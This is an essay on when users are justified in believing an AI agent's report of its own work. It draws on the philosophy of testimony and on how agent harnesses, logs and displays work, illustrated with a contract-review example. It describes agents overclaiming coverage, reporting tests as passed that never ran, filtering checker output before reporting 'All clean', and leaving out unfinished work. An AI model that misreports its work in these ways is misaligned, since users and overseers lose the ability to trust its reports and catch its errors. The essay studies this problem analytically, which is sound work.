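# When an AI agent's report of its own actions justifies belief

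## What a user relies on when an agent reports its work

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, with tools such as search, files, email or code. When it finishes, it sends the user a report of what it did and found, and many users read little else. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that software developers rarely follow each action of a coding agent, so the report often becomes their main account of what changed.

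In older automation, an engineer designed the operator's display or warning light and decided what it would show. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, point out that agents break this arrangement, because a single process produces both the behaviour and the description of it. Whether a reader has good reason to believe such a description is a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief, but it also matters to engineers and auditors.

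Suppose a user at a company gives an agent a folder of 40 supplier contracts and asks it to find the ones that lack a termination clause (which lets a party end the contract early) and write to those suppliers. Some minutes later, the agent reports, "I read all 40 contracts. Three lack the clause. I emailed those suppliers." The user has not opened the folder and did not watch the agent work.

### From the request to the report

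An agent has two main parts: the model, which produces text, and the harness, which is the ordinary software that surrounds the model and does everything else. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* states that "the model never runs anything." To open a file, the model emits a request, and the harness carries it out. The request and its result together are called a tool call.

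*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a request for a tool call or a message to the user. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model returns a message without requesting a tool call.

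With the contracts, the first prompt holds the user's request and descriptions of tools for listing a folder, opening files and sending mail. The model may begin by writing a plan to list the folder, open each contract, look for the clause and email the suppliers whose contracts lack it. Codex has a tool for writing and updating such plans, but an agent can also state its plan in prose. The model then calls the listing tool, and the harness returns 40 file names. When the model calls the tool for opening the first contract, the harness adds the contract's text to the prompt. The prompt keeps growing in this way, and it is the model's only source of information about the run when it picks the next step and when it writes the report.

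The working text has a maximum length, and if a long run fills it, the harness replaces older material with a summary. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, documentation for developers who build agents on its Claude models, the summary keeps recent exchanges and key decisions, but specific instructions from early in the run may drop out. So by the time the agent reaches contract 35, a line such as "contracts 1–20 checked, one without the clause" may have replaced the full text of the first 20 contracts, and the agent's report on them would then be a summary of that summary.

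The agent may also hand part of the job to a second agent, say contracts 21 to 40. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains that the second agent's tool calls and their results stay with it. Only its final message returns to the first agent, which may summarise that message again for the user. For those 20 contracts, then, the first agent relies on a report, much like the user. If the second agent reaches its step limit after contract 33, recent versions of Anthropic's harness mark its output as partial and pass that mark to the first agent, but whether the user learns of it depends on what the first agent writes.

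The last step is the agent's report. Anthropic's documentation walks through a run in which an agent repairs failing software tests and closes with "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." That sentence is true because the agent had just re-run the tests and they had passed. But a run ends when the agent makes no further tool request, whatever its closing message contains. A developer can add a check that runs when the agent finishes, but has to write it. The harness labels a run "success" if it ended normally rather than by hitting a limit or an error, so an agent that opened 31 contracts and then stopped on its own would also get that label.

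### Plan, log and report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish three records that a run leaves: the plan, the log and the report. The model writes the plan and the report. The harness writes the log, adding an entry as each tool call happens. In the contracts case, the log would hold a folder listing, a call for each file the agent opened, along with the text returned, and a call for each email, with its recipient. Because the agent does not write the log, a user can check the plan and the report against it.

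The plan is weak evidence of what happened, because an agent can list 40 contracts in its plan and open only 31. The log is far better evidence, although the model influences what it contains by choosing which calls to request. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent filtered a code checker's output to keep only lines with the word "Checked", and then reported "All clean." The remaining line showed that the check had run, but not that it had found no errors, and a later check found a formatting error.

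All three records describe things outside themselves, in this case the contracts, the sent-mail folder and the suppliers' inboxes. Some disagreements can be settled only by checking those directly. A log can show that the agent opened contract 12 and received its text, but somebody has to read contract 12 to find out whether the agent understood it.

### What each sentence claims

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the statements in coding agents' reports into claims that the agent did something, claims that it refrained from something, and claims about the result. Classifying the statements in the contracts report requires two more kinds: coverage claims, about how much the agent examined, and source claims, about what a document says.

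| Words in the report | Kind of claim | What would make it false | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I read … contracts" | Action | The agent listed the file names and opened nothing | The log |
| "… all 40" | Coverage | Nine files stayed unopened | The log, set beside the folder |
| "Three lack the clause" | Source | One of the three has the clause under another heading, or a fourth lacks it | The contracts |
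| "I emailed those suppliers" | Action | The agent saved drafts, or wrote to two of the three | The log and the sent-mail folder |
| "The suppliers have had notice" (absent from the report, though a reader may infer it) | Outcome | An address was out of date and the message bounced | The mailbox, or the suppliers |

An agent's claim to have "read" a file is ambiguous, so testing agents on file reviews requires a definition. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) counts a file as "touched" when the agent's tool calls have returned at least one line that occurs in no other file. A file name alone is not enough. The standard is deliberately lenient because an agent may reasonably search a file without going through all of it. If the contracts agent searched the folder for the word "termination" and got back one distinctive line from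 each file, it would have touched all 40 contracts without reading any of them through, which is less than a lawyer checking for a missing clause would mean by "read".

The sentences also depend on one another. If the agent opened only 31 contracts, "three lack the clause" may be correct for those 31 but wrong for the whole folder, so a user who doubts that the agent opened every contract also has to doubt the count.

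Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that readers most need to check claims about outcomes, which a log of actions is least able to confirm directly. In one of their cases, an agent claimed "All tests pass", but its log held only searches through the test files, and it had never run the tests. An agent can also do real work and still report a false outcome. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that set out to repair a database with missing tables. It added code to create the tables, accurately reported the edit, and told the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine that the new code relied on was discarding every command.

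### Overclaims, omissions and errors of fact

A report is an overclaim when it describes work that the log shows the agent did not do. This closely follows the definition by Smyth and colleagues, who stress that identifying an overclaim requires no guess about intent and does not depend on the quality of the delivered work. If the agent opened 31 contracts and wrote "I read all 40", it overclaimed, even if the count of three it reported is correct. If it had written "I read 31 contracts; nine remain", the report would have been accurate even though the job was unfinished.

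An omission leaves out something the user would need to know. After opening 31 contracts, the agent might have reported only "Three contracts lack the clause." It would not have claimed any work it didn't do, but most readers would assume the count covered the whole folder. Smyth and colleagues class both this kind of omission and an explicit overclaim as misleading. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich use "omission" more broadly, for every logged action that no statement in the report refers to. By that measure, any short report omits most of its run, and nobody wants a line for each file opened. An omission matters to the user if the missing item would have changed what they believed or did.

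An agent can report its own work accurately and still be wrong about the world. Suppose it opened every page of all 40 contracts but overlooked a termination right in one of them, under the heading "Expiry and exit". It could truthfully report opening every page while wrongly reporting that the contract has no termination right. Or suppose it read the file correctly, but the parties signed an amendment last year that nobody put in the folder. The agent's account of its work would match the log, and the user would still come away with a false belief about the contract.

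None of this settles whether the agent was dishonest. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent dishonest only when it is supposed to report faithfully and explicitly states something that conflicts with what it judges to be true as it writes the report. In the paper's example, a log records a failed test, the model's written reasoning notes the failure, and the report then states that all tests passed. Without the reasoning, the log would prove that the report was false but not whether the agent was dishonest. Under this definition, an omission is never dishonest because it makes no explicit claim.

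The harness can also cause a false report. Xiao and colleagues note that if the harness loses a tool result, the model may form a mistaken judgment and report it faithfully. Suppose contract 12 failed to open, and the harness dropped the record of that failure when it condensed the working text. The report "I read all 40 contracts" would then be false even though it matched the model's judgment. Whether the error came from the harness or the model matters a great deal to whoever has to repair the system, but in both cases the user has a contract that wasn't read.

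An unsupported claim can still be true. Yang and colleagues distinguish claims that the records contradict from claims that merely go beyond what the records establish. If the log contains no evidence of whether the emails arrived, the claim that "the suppliers have had notice" is unsupported, but it may well be true.

### Justification, knowledge, reliability and defeaters

A person's belief is justified when they hold it on a proper basis, even if it turns out to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005) gives the example of Julia, whose birth certificate, medical records and family all put her birthday on July 15. If someone recorded the wrong date when she was born, her belief about her birthday is false but still justified. In the same way, a user could be justified in believing a false report from an agent that has an excellent record on similar jobs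 but made a mistake on this one.

Knowledge also requires that the belief be true, and not merely by luck. Suppose the agent opened 31 contracts, found three without the clause, and correctly assumed that the other nine had it. The user's belief that only three contracts lack the clause is true, and the user may have good grounds for it. But the belief would have been false if one of the unopened contracts had lacked the clause, so the user does not know it. Philosophers call cases like this Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who showed in 1963 that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. The luck matters in practice because the user will probably rely on the next report as well.

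Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Evidentialists say it is the believer's evidence. Reliabilists, whose position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) sets out, say it is whether the process that produced the belief tends to yield truths. In the contracts example, the user's evidence is three confident sentences and perhaps some earlier reports that turned out well, while reliability depends on how often such reports are right. A user who has only seen the agent handle five-file jobs may have good evidence for believing its report on a 40-file job, even if its reports on jobs that size are unreliable. Reliability can also vary with the kind of claim. An agent may describe its emails accurately but overstate how much it read, and controlled tests have found this kind of overstatement to be common.

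A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. Two of the kinds described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* apply to the contracts. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false. The user would have one after opening one of the three contracts and finding a termination clause on page 14. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the grounds for a belief support it, and it leaves open whether the belief is true. In the encyclopedia's example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, then learns that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their look is now weak evidence of it. Similarly, if the user learned that the agent's file tool returns only the first two pages of each document, the report would no longer be a good reason to think the three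 contracts lack the clause, though they may still lack it.

Suppose the agent read all 40 contracts, but a recording fault left nine of them out of the log, which the user has never opened. On one family of theories, this gap can keep the user from knowing that the agent read all 40, even though the user's belief is true and stays justified until they see the log. Philosophers disagree about which unseen facts have this effect, since some, like this gap, are misleading. One proposal counts evidence that a person could easily check, such as an unopened letter in a stack of mail. A log that the user could open with one click is much like that letter.

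The user wants warranted trust, which means relying on the report for good reasons and not only out of a feeling of confidence. Reading all 40 contracts would provide those reasons, but the user would then be doing the agent's job. The question is how much the user can justifiably believe from the three sentences alone, and what more they need before believing the rest. The answer depends partly on whether such a report is testimony, like a colleague's word, or something closer to an instrument reading. It also depends on the claim. Checking the sent-mail folder may be enough for the emails. For the 37 contracts that have the clause, the agent could quote it and give the page. The other three are harder to verify because an absent clause can't be quoted, so the user has to rely on the agent having gone through every page.

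## Whether an agent's report is testimony or an instrument reading

Suppose a paralegal instead of an agent had sent the user those three sentences about the supplier contracts. Most people would believe her without asking for proof. Philosophers call it testimony when a speaker tells a hearer something and the hearer forms a belief from it. The user might also look at the file counter at the bottom of the screen and learn that the folder holds 40 files, which is more like reading a thermometer. An agent's report is worded like the paralegal's message, but it comes from software, like the file count.

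Whether a report is testimony or an instrument reading affects what the user needs before believing it. On some theories, a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is a reason for doubt. Few people would extend this to an unfamiliar gauge, whose user needs some reason to think it works.

Users treat AI systems more like speakers than instruments. Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that people argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get frustrated when they are evasive, and that nobody behaves this way towards a thermometer. Petruzella borrows Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker's distinction between an informant, whom we judge for honesty and competence, and a "mere source" such as a thermometer, which we check only for calibration. Petruzella grants that the evidence for these habits is informal. The habits might also be mistaken, and developers encourage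 them by building systems that write in the first person and apologise.

### What a hearer needs before believing a speaker

One of the main questions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* is whether testimony justifies belief by itself or only through perception, memory and inference. David Hume took the second view, now called reductionism, in 1748. He held that we trust witnesses only because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts. Elizabeth Fricker, a modern reductionist discussed in Grindrod's *Computational Beliefs* (2019), asks the hearer to assess the particular speaker, since everyone knows that people make mistakes and sometimes mislead. On her view, the user needs some reason to think that this paralegal is careful and honest.

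Anti-reductionists think this requirement is too strict. Thomas Reid, writing in 1764, held that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. C. A. J. Coady added that nobody has checked more than a small fraction of all testimony, so experience gives too little evidence to justify trusting testimony in general. Tyler Burge argued that a hearer may presume that a statement presented as true comes from a rational source, and may therefore believe it by default. Reasons for doubt, called defeaters, can remove this default right. For example, the user would no longer have a default right to believe the paralegal after learning that she had been out of the office all day.

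According to assurance views of testimony, part of the reason to believe a speaker is that she accepts responsibility for the truth of what she says. When the paralegal tells the user that she read all 40 contracts, she gives her word, and the user can demand an explanation if she didn't read them.

Jennifer Lackey judges testimony by the reliability of the statement rather than by whether the speaker believes it. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, recount her example of a creationist teacher who teaches evolution without believing it. The pupils can still learn from her because what she tells them is reliable.

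### Does the default right extend to agents?

Grindrod argues that Burge's presumption, that we may believe what we are told by default, does not extend to apps that run on machine learning, such as Google Maps. The presumption makes sense for people because rational members of a community must mostly tell the truth to take part in it, and apps are not members. Suppose an unfamiliar app appears on Bertrand's phone with the message that someone in California has read his paper and was not impressed. The app gives no information about how it works or who made it. Grindrod thinks Bertrand has no right to believe the message by default.

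An agent that makes and revises plans looks more like a rational source than a traffic map does. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, call language models "epistemic agents" because they pursue epistemic goals autonomously and shape what people know. But an agent can do both while overstating its work, so calling it an epistemic agent does not restore Burge's presumption.

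Users of a well-known agent are better placed than Bertrand because they have some reasons to trust it. Grindrod lists several reasons that could justify relying on an app: it has given right answers before, its maker or a friend vouches for its accuracy, or its maker would not have released it if it were unreliable. Users can easily overestimate an agent's past accuracy. If they never opened the folder after earlier jobs, they know that nobody complained about those reports, but not whether the coverage claims in them were true. A developer's accuracy figure may come from different tasks, and the agent's release is even weaker evidence that it is reliable.

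Perhaps users can weed out false reports for themselves. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, takes up a suggestion by Adam Carter that such filtering would support an anti-reductionist view of ChatGPT, and works out how much it could achieve. Let *a* be the probability that an output is true. Let *b* be the probability that the user judges it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The user ends up with a true belief with probability *ab* and a false one with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so the share of the user's beliefs that are true is

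*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If the source is right 60% of the time and the user judges correctly 90% of the time (*b* = 0.9), about 93% of the resulting beliefs are true. This share depends heavily on *b*. If the user judges no better than chance, *b* is 0.5 and 60% of the beliefs are true, which is the accuracy of the source itself. Somebody who reads "I read all 40 contracts" without access to the log is close to that position, because the agent could write the same sentence after opening only 31 files. The same user might judge very accurately if the report named a supplier that the company had never dealt with.

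A paralegal also risks their reputation and job by making a false report. The 2025 essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that people who assert something should stake some reputation on it, so that others can track their reliability, and should be open to questions about it. An agent can have a reputation in the sense of a known record. Iizuka points out that many people use the same system and can share the faults they find, so they can learn more about it than anyone could about one paralegal. But the agent has no job to lose over a false report, though the company that sells it may lose customers if they find out.

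Training might supply the missing pressure, since developers can penalise false reports, but this depends on what they check. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that language models inherit "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing", and that this inheritance supports belief only if correction that responds to the facts survives training. Graders who compared reports with logs would provide such correction, but graders who saw only the reports would reward whatever sounded complete. The paper also predicts that training will preserve the general features of a practice more consistently than it preserves where a claim came from or which facts would defeat it. If that holds for work reports, a model will learn to write reports that sound conscientious more readily than it learns to base each sentence on a tool call.

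Even someone who would believe a stranger's directions to the station therefore has reason to withhold that default from an agent.

### Who answers for the report

Assurance views make it harder to count an agent's report as testimony. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) start from the common view that machines cannot bear moral responsibility. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they treat an assertion as an action that commits the speaker to defending a claim with reasons. They argue that because a machine cannot answer for its actions, it cannot answer for its assertions, so its output is not testimony.

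They illustrate this with Brandom's parrot, which has learned to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener may infer that something red is nearby, because the squawk and the colour reliably go together. But the listener alone is responsible for that inference, and it would make no sense to ask the parrot to defend its claim.

Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. In the contracts case, it is hard to say who that would be. The developer may vouch for the agent in general, but nobody there has seen this report. Freiman and Miller consider the same difficulty in the case of a father taking his daughter's temperature. The thermometer's makers may vouch for its general accuracy, but not for the reading of 38.2°C.

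They reply that human speakers don't always stand behind what they pass on either. In their example, a police officer sends a paperboy to ask how his wife is. The question travels through a chain of neighbours, and "She's fine" comes back the same way. Each messenger vouches only for passing the message on accurately, not for her health. An agent's source claims could work like this when it relays what a contract says, but its action claims cannot, because no earlier speaker opened the files and told the agent about it.

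Courts have started to decide who is liable when chatbots make false statements to the public. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot had credited its two managing directors with specialist titles they did not hold. The judgment was not yet final when Eckert described it in *Liability for AI* (2026). According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, which is consistent with a 2024 decision in Canada.

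If the contracts agent wrote something false to a supplier, the user's company might similarly be liable for it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) discuss using AI systems to make "proxy assertions" on behalf of people, and the emails to suppliers fit that description. The report to the user does not, because the agent is not writing it on anyone else's behalf. Liability also does not make a statement credible. Sparrow and Flenady usually expect whoever vouches for a machine to be able to assess whether it is working properly, but a clinic can be liable for answers that nobody there has checked.

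They still allow that a person can watch a machine over time, find that its outputs track the facts, and form beliefs on that basis. Lackey's account leads to a similar conclusion. She reserves testimony for persons, but Freiman and Miller report a challenge from Billy Wheeler, who asks why a machine could not testify if the creationist teacher can do so without believing what she teaches. If reliability is what matters, the user has to find out whether reports like this one are reliable, just as they would with a gauge's readings.

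### Reading the report like a gauge

On Ernest Sosa's account, which Grindrod applies to apps, an instrument is reliable about some field of facts if it would not easily deliver a falsehood about them, given how it is built and where it is placed. The user also needs a basis for assuming that it is reliable, such as past results or the word of others. Sanford Goldberg distinguishes more sharply between instruments and people. On his view, how well justified a user is in believing a paralegal's report depends partly on how carefully the paralegal worked, whereas trust in a thermometer is only as well justified as the user's own grounds for relying on it.

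Freiman and Miller add that instruments are reliable only because people keep them reliable. Early water and mercury thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists adjusted them to agree as closely as possible, then used the best ones as the standard for the next generation. Even atomic clocks tick at slightly different rates, and standard time is a weighted average of several. Their keepers recalibrate the clocks when they drift too far apart.

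A gauge can be useful without being accurate. Iizuka gives the example of a clock that its owner always keeps ten minutes fast. The owner can work out the time from it because the error is constant, but could not do so with a clock that was sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. The user needs a stable link between the output and the world, good reason to think the link is stable, and a reliable way of turning the output into a belief.

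An agent's report could be informative in the same way. Suppose the company compared several hundred earlier reports with their logs and found that whenever the agent claimed to have read a whole folder, it had opened at least three quarters of the files. On that evidence, the user could justifiably believe that it opened at least 30 of the 40 contracts. This is less than the report claims, and too little for someone who needs to find every missing clause.

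But the link would have to stay the same from one run to the next. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) doubts that a single accuracy figure for chatbots makes sense, because accuracy varies with the system, the topic and the wording of the prompt, and engineers may change a system between conversations. Sosa's definition helps somewhat, because it requires reliability only within a field. A company that reviews similar folders every month with a fixed version of the model could check the model's reports against the logs, and researchers have measured error rates on some standard tasks. A user who gives an agent a different job every day has no such field in which to measure its reliability.

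Another problem is that an agent words each report afresh, whereas the designers of a gauge decide what each mark on the dial means. One run may end with "I read all 40 contracts" and another with "I reviewed the folder", and someone has to decide whether to count these as the same reading. Omissions are a worse problem because a report that leaves out the nine unopened contracts looks complete, while a gauge with a dead battery has a blank display.

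Treating an agent's report as an instrument reading suits a narrow type of claim, one that someone has checked against the log many times when the agent made it in similar words under similar conditions. Few users have checked the reports they receive this way.

### Proposals for a category in between

Freiman and Miller propose the term "quasi-testimony" for machine output that meets two conditions. The machine's designers must have built it to produce language that people experience much like testimony. The output must also conform to an epistemic norm derived from or close to the norm for human testimony in the same setting. An automated gate announcement at an airport qualifies because passengers expect it to be as accurate as one made by an employee. Photographs are excluded because they are not linguistic.

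The contracts report easily meets the language condition. It is harder to tell whether it meets the norms condition, because the user sees no sign of which norm governed the output. Designers can also put other aims ahead of truth. An engineer told Freiman and Miller that when a call centre's recording tells callers they are third in line, the designers may have chosen that number to keep people from hanging up.

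Parts of the 2020 account are also out of date. Freiman and Miller thought that machine assertions differed from human ones partly because they were scripted and tied to particular contexts, and that the concept would need rethinking if this changed. Agents now write unscripted reports about jobs that their developers never foresaw. No person wrote the sentence "I read all 40 contracts", so a user can't rely on a human writer to have got its wording right, as a passenger can with a gate announcement.

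Freiman later proposed a third category, "technology-based belief", alongside beliefs based on testimony and on instruments. The source is nonhuman, like a gauge, but it produces sentences, like a person giving testimony. That is a fair description of the contracts report. Iizuka objects that the proposal doesn't explain when such beliefs are justified, so it doesn't help the user decide what to believe.

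Iizuka instead classifies beliefs by how the user interprets the output. Users who accept it at face value regard the system as a testifier and depend on its reliability and their own filtering. Users who draw some other conclusion from it regard the system as an instrument and depend on knowing its quirks. For example, Iizuka found that ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese words for losing a contest or a lawsuit, and a translator who knows this can substitute the right word.

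A user could divide the contracts report in the same way. If the agent's claims about emails have always matched the sent-mail folder, the user can accept "I emailed those suppliers" as stated, but treat "all 40" as a sign that the agent opened most of the files. A practical advantage of Iizuka's scheme is that the user doesn't have to judge the whole report the same way.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes keeping the concept of testimony unchanged and modeling AI systems as if they were human testifiers. Bell draws on Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science, which sorts the features of two things into those they share, those they don't, and those nobody has yet compared. For a paralegal and an agent reviewing files, one shared feature is that the user can ask either of them for a page number. One difference is that only the paralegal would remember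 a dull afternoon of reading. An open question is whether the agent tends to skip the last few files, as a tired person might.

In an abstract for a talk, published by UC Irvine (2026), Ted Mark suggests that a language model can generate indirect reports of what some speaker would say in response to a prompt. For its output to justify belief, that speaker must, among other things, be an authority on the subject. This may work for a general question about termination clauses, because what a good lawyer would say is good evidence. Reports of actions are a special case. A good paralegal would finish this job by saying "I read all 40 contracts," but knowing that gives the user no information about what the agent did.

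### Why familiar checks give little help

Magnus examines five ways people decide whether to believe something they read online, and argues that each works badly for chatbots. One is to ask whether the source has authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't have any, because it has a model of how people write and talk but no independent connection to what they are talking about. In 2023, a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of the lawyers questioned whether the cases existed, ChatGPT claimed to have confirmed them in legal databases, which it couldn't search.

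Unlike the chatbot in that story, agents can open files and search databases, so an agent's statement about contract 12 may be based on the contract's text. This weakens Magnus's argument about authority. It does not help a user who sees only the final message, because an agent with a database tool can still report a search it never ran.

A report's style is also a poor guide to its accuracy. People who write fluently about a subject have usually learned something about it, but a language model can write fluently without that knowledge. Work reports have a recognisable style, with exact counts and perhaps a small difficulty overcome, and an agent that opened only 31 of 40 contracts can write in that style as easily as one that opened them all.

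Magnus accepts that readers can also catch some errors by rejecting plainly implausible claims. They would immediately reject a report on 41 contracts from a folder of 40, for example. But most overclaims are plausible because they describe exactly the work the user requested.

A user who already knows that contract 7 lacks the clause may be reassured to find it on the agent's list. Magnus calls this check calibration. It works with an ordinary source because it would be a coincidence if the source became unreliable exactly where the reader's knowledge ran out. But Magnus found that ChatGPT could answer well about a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science and then give a wrong answer about a closely related thesis that appears in only a handful of papers. Similarly, the agent could be right about contract 7 without having opened contract 38.

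Finally, the user could consult several sources. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and that anyone who also consults traditional sources has little need for the chatbot. With delegated work, the traditional source is the folder itself, and reading it would defeat the purpose of using an agent. A second agent could still be worth running, because if it returned a different list of contracts, the user would know that at least one list was wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both agents might have missed the same clause for the same reason.

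Magnus's argument puts the burden on the user to explain why a particular output deserves belief. It does not prove that nobody could trust a chatbot, because Magnus allows that other methods may exist and that people can combine these five.

### Authority about one's own actions

Another reason for the user to believe the paralegal is that she is talking about her own actions. If she says "I'm printing the contracts" on her way to the printer, nobody asks how she found out. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. She called this practical knowledge.

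In her best-known example, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical, but they have different purposes. If the shopper's list includes butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought. If the detective records that margarine as butter, the mistake is in the detective's list.

This authority has limits. Anscombe held that an action is intentional only "under a description". *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) uses this idea to explain how one movement can be intentional as reaching for a book and unintentional as knocking over a cup. The paper also cites experiments in which people expected someone acting intentionally to be aware of carrying out the intention. Donald Davidson pointed out that this awareness can be missing,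 as when someone pressing hard on a pen to make ten carbon copies is succeeding without knowing whether the tenth is legible.

Agents arguably have something like practical knowledge. The model writes the request that causes the harness to open contract 12, so its words help bring the action about, as the shopper's list does. If the file fails to open, the agent can keep the same goal and try again. Its plan may also contain the only statement that it was looking for a termination clause, since a log entry for opening contract 12 doesn't show why the agent opened it. People already take some reports of this kind seriously, such as Petruzella's example of an AI system reporting that it has no access to real-time information.

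The paralegal's authority is also weaker at the end of the afternoon than it was on the way to the printer, because she is now relying on memory and perhaps her notes. She could be wrong about whether she got as far as contract 38.

The case against starts from how an agent writes its report. The model works out what "I" did only from its prompt, part of which may by then be a summary, much as the detective would from his notes. The paralegal might notice if somebody swapped her notes for a colleague's, because she would remember doing different work. If a fault put the record of another run into the agent's prompt, the model would have no separate memory to compare it with, and it might well report the other run's work as its own. An agent can make a similar mistake without any such fault, by writing "I read all 40 contracts" when a second agent handled half of them.

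Training is another reason to doubt an agent's report. Petruzella describes a "credibility trap" in what AI systems say about their inner states: if developers have trained a system to describe itself in any particular way, its descriptions may reflect the training rather than the states. A report such as "I checked each contract carefully" could also reflect training rather than what the agent did. Nobody can directly inspect the inner states Petruzella discusses, but the harness can record whether the agent opened each contract.

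How much authority an agent has therefore depends on the claim. While it is working, its statement of what it is trying to do deserves some weight, because that text influences its next step. Once it has finished, its claims about what it did are interpretations of a record, and a user who can open the log can read that record directly. Even the paralegal would need to count to check the coverage claim. Neither she nor the agent has any special authority on whether three contracts lack the clause or whether the emails arrived.

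Anscombe's lists also help explain some overclaims. The agent's plan to open 40 contracts is like the shopping list. If the agent opens only 31, it should open the other nine. Its report should be like the detective's list, and match what it did. If the agent writes "I read all 40 contracts" because its plan called for 40, it has reported its plan instead of what it did.

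## What justification is lost when the sources cannot be seen

A user who watched the file names go by would notice an agent stopping at contract 31, whatever the agent later reported. Few users see that much, and how much they miss depends on when in the run each source stops being visible.

### Where sources drop out of view

The harness may replace a contract's text with a summary partway through a long run, and a very long document may never enter the prompt whole. According to Anthropic's (2026) release notes for its coding agent, Claude Code, the harness now writes any tool result longer than 50,000 characters to disk to save space in the prompt, down from a limit of 100,000 until 24 February 2026. A contract of about 20 dense pages would exceed the new limit, and the agent would have to open the saved file to read all of it.

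If a second agent reads contracts 21 to 40, the first agent never has their text. In February 2026 Anthropic fixed a bug that returned the raw record of a background agent's work instead of its final answer, and in March it made these final reports more concise. Both changes save space but leave the first agent with less to check. The user may see even less. Anthropic's *Changelog* says that people following a session through Remote Control can now watch a second agent's tool calls if it runs in the foreground, but that background agents, which are the default, "still show status only".

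The model's reasoning can be hidden from users too. Claude Code used to show summaries of it during interactive sessions, but Anthropic has turned these off by default, so users must change a setting to see them.

Finally, the display can omit information that the harness has recorded. In early 2026, a user of Cursor, another coding tool, complained that once the agent had finished with a file, the screen showed only the word "Read", without the filename (forum thread, *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*).

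A larger dispute followed in February, when Anthropic changed Claude Code to show a count such as "Read 4 files" instead of the file names. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing on Hacker News as bcherny, explained that the first version could work unattended for less than 30 seconds, but the current one often ran for minutes, hours or days, so its list of actions could overwhelm a terminal window. Anthropic's staff had tried the shorter display for over a month, and Cherny reported that most users preferred it.

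The developers who objected mostly wanted to see the file names so they could step in early. One, a chief technology officer, said that files containing the word "payment" may belong to unrelated parts of a business, and that a glance at the first few names shows whether the agent is looking in the right place. Another missed being able to see the model's reasoning, because the model often wrote that it needed to look at certain things and then didn't. A third saw no use in knowing only that the agent had read two files.

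A file count alone would be more useful to the contracts user, because "Read 31 files" would immediately show that the coverage claim was false. But it would not show whether the agent had opened the signed contracts or earlier drafts.

Anthropic responded by making the "verbose" setting list file paths, and by showing the current file's name while the agent is reading it. Sawers (2026), in *Claude Code hid file-access data*, reported that the details were still in session logs on users' own computers, and that an outside tool had rebuilt the old view from them. Hiding the details therefore left users who relied on the default display with less evidence, even though the logs preserved it.

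### Knowing without having the evidence

A user who cannot see the sources may still know as much as one who can. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig argued that people can know things without having the evidence for them. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. Either each of them can know the result while lacking most of the evidence, or only the group knows it. Hardwig thought that a layperson can rationally believe an expert's conclusion if the layperson has good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons for it.

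By this standard, the user could know that three contracts lack the clause without opening any of them, but only if the user has good reason to think that the agent has the evidence. In a later paper, cited by Marchal and colleagues, Hardwig made trust depend on the speaker being truthful and recognising the limits of their own expertise. An agent that writes "all 40" after opening 31 files is not being truthful, and it may also be failing to recognise the limits of its expertise.

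However good the agent's character, the user can rely on someone else's reasons only if someone has them. For each part of the physics result, some member of the team had the evidence. But if the agent left nine contracts unopened, nobody has the evidence about those nine.

### What a novice can go on

Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He proposed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, other experts' appraisals of their competence, signs of interest or bias, and their track records. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, recommends these as a starting point for judging chatbots. A user who has only the contracts report can use some of this evidence.

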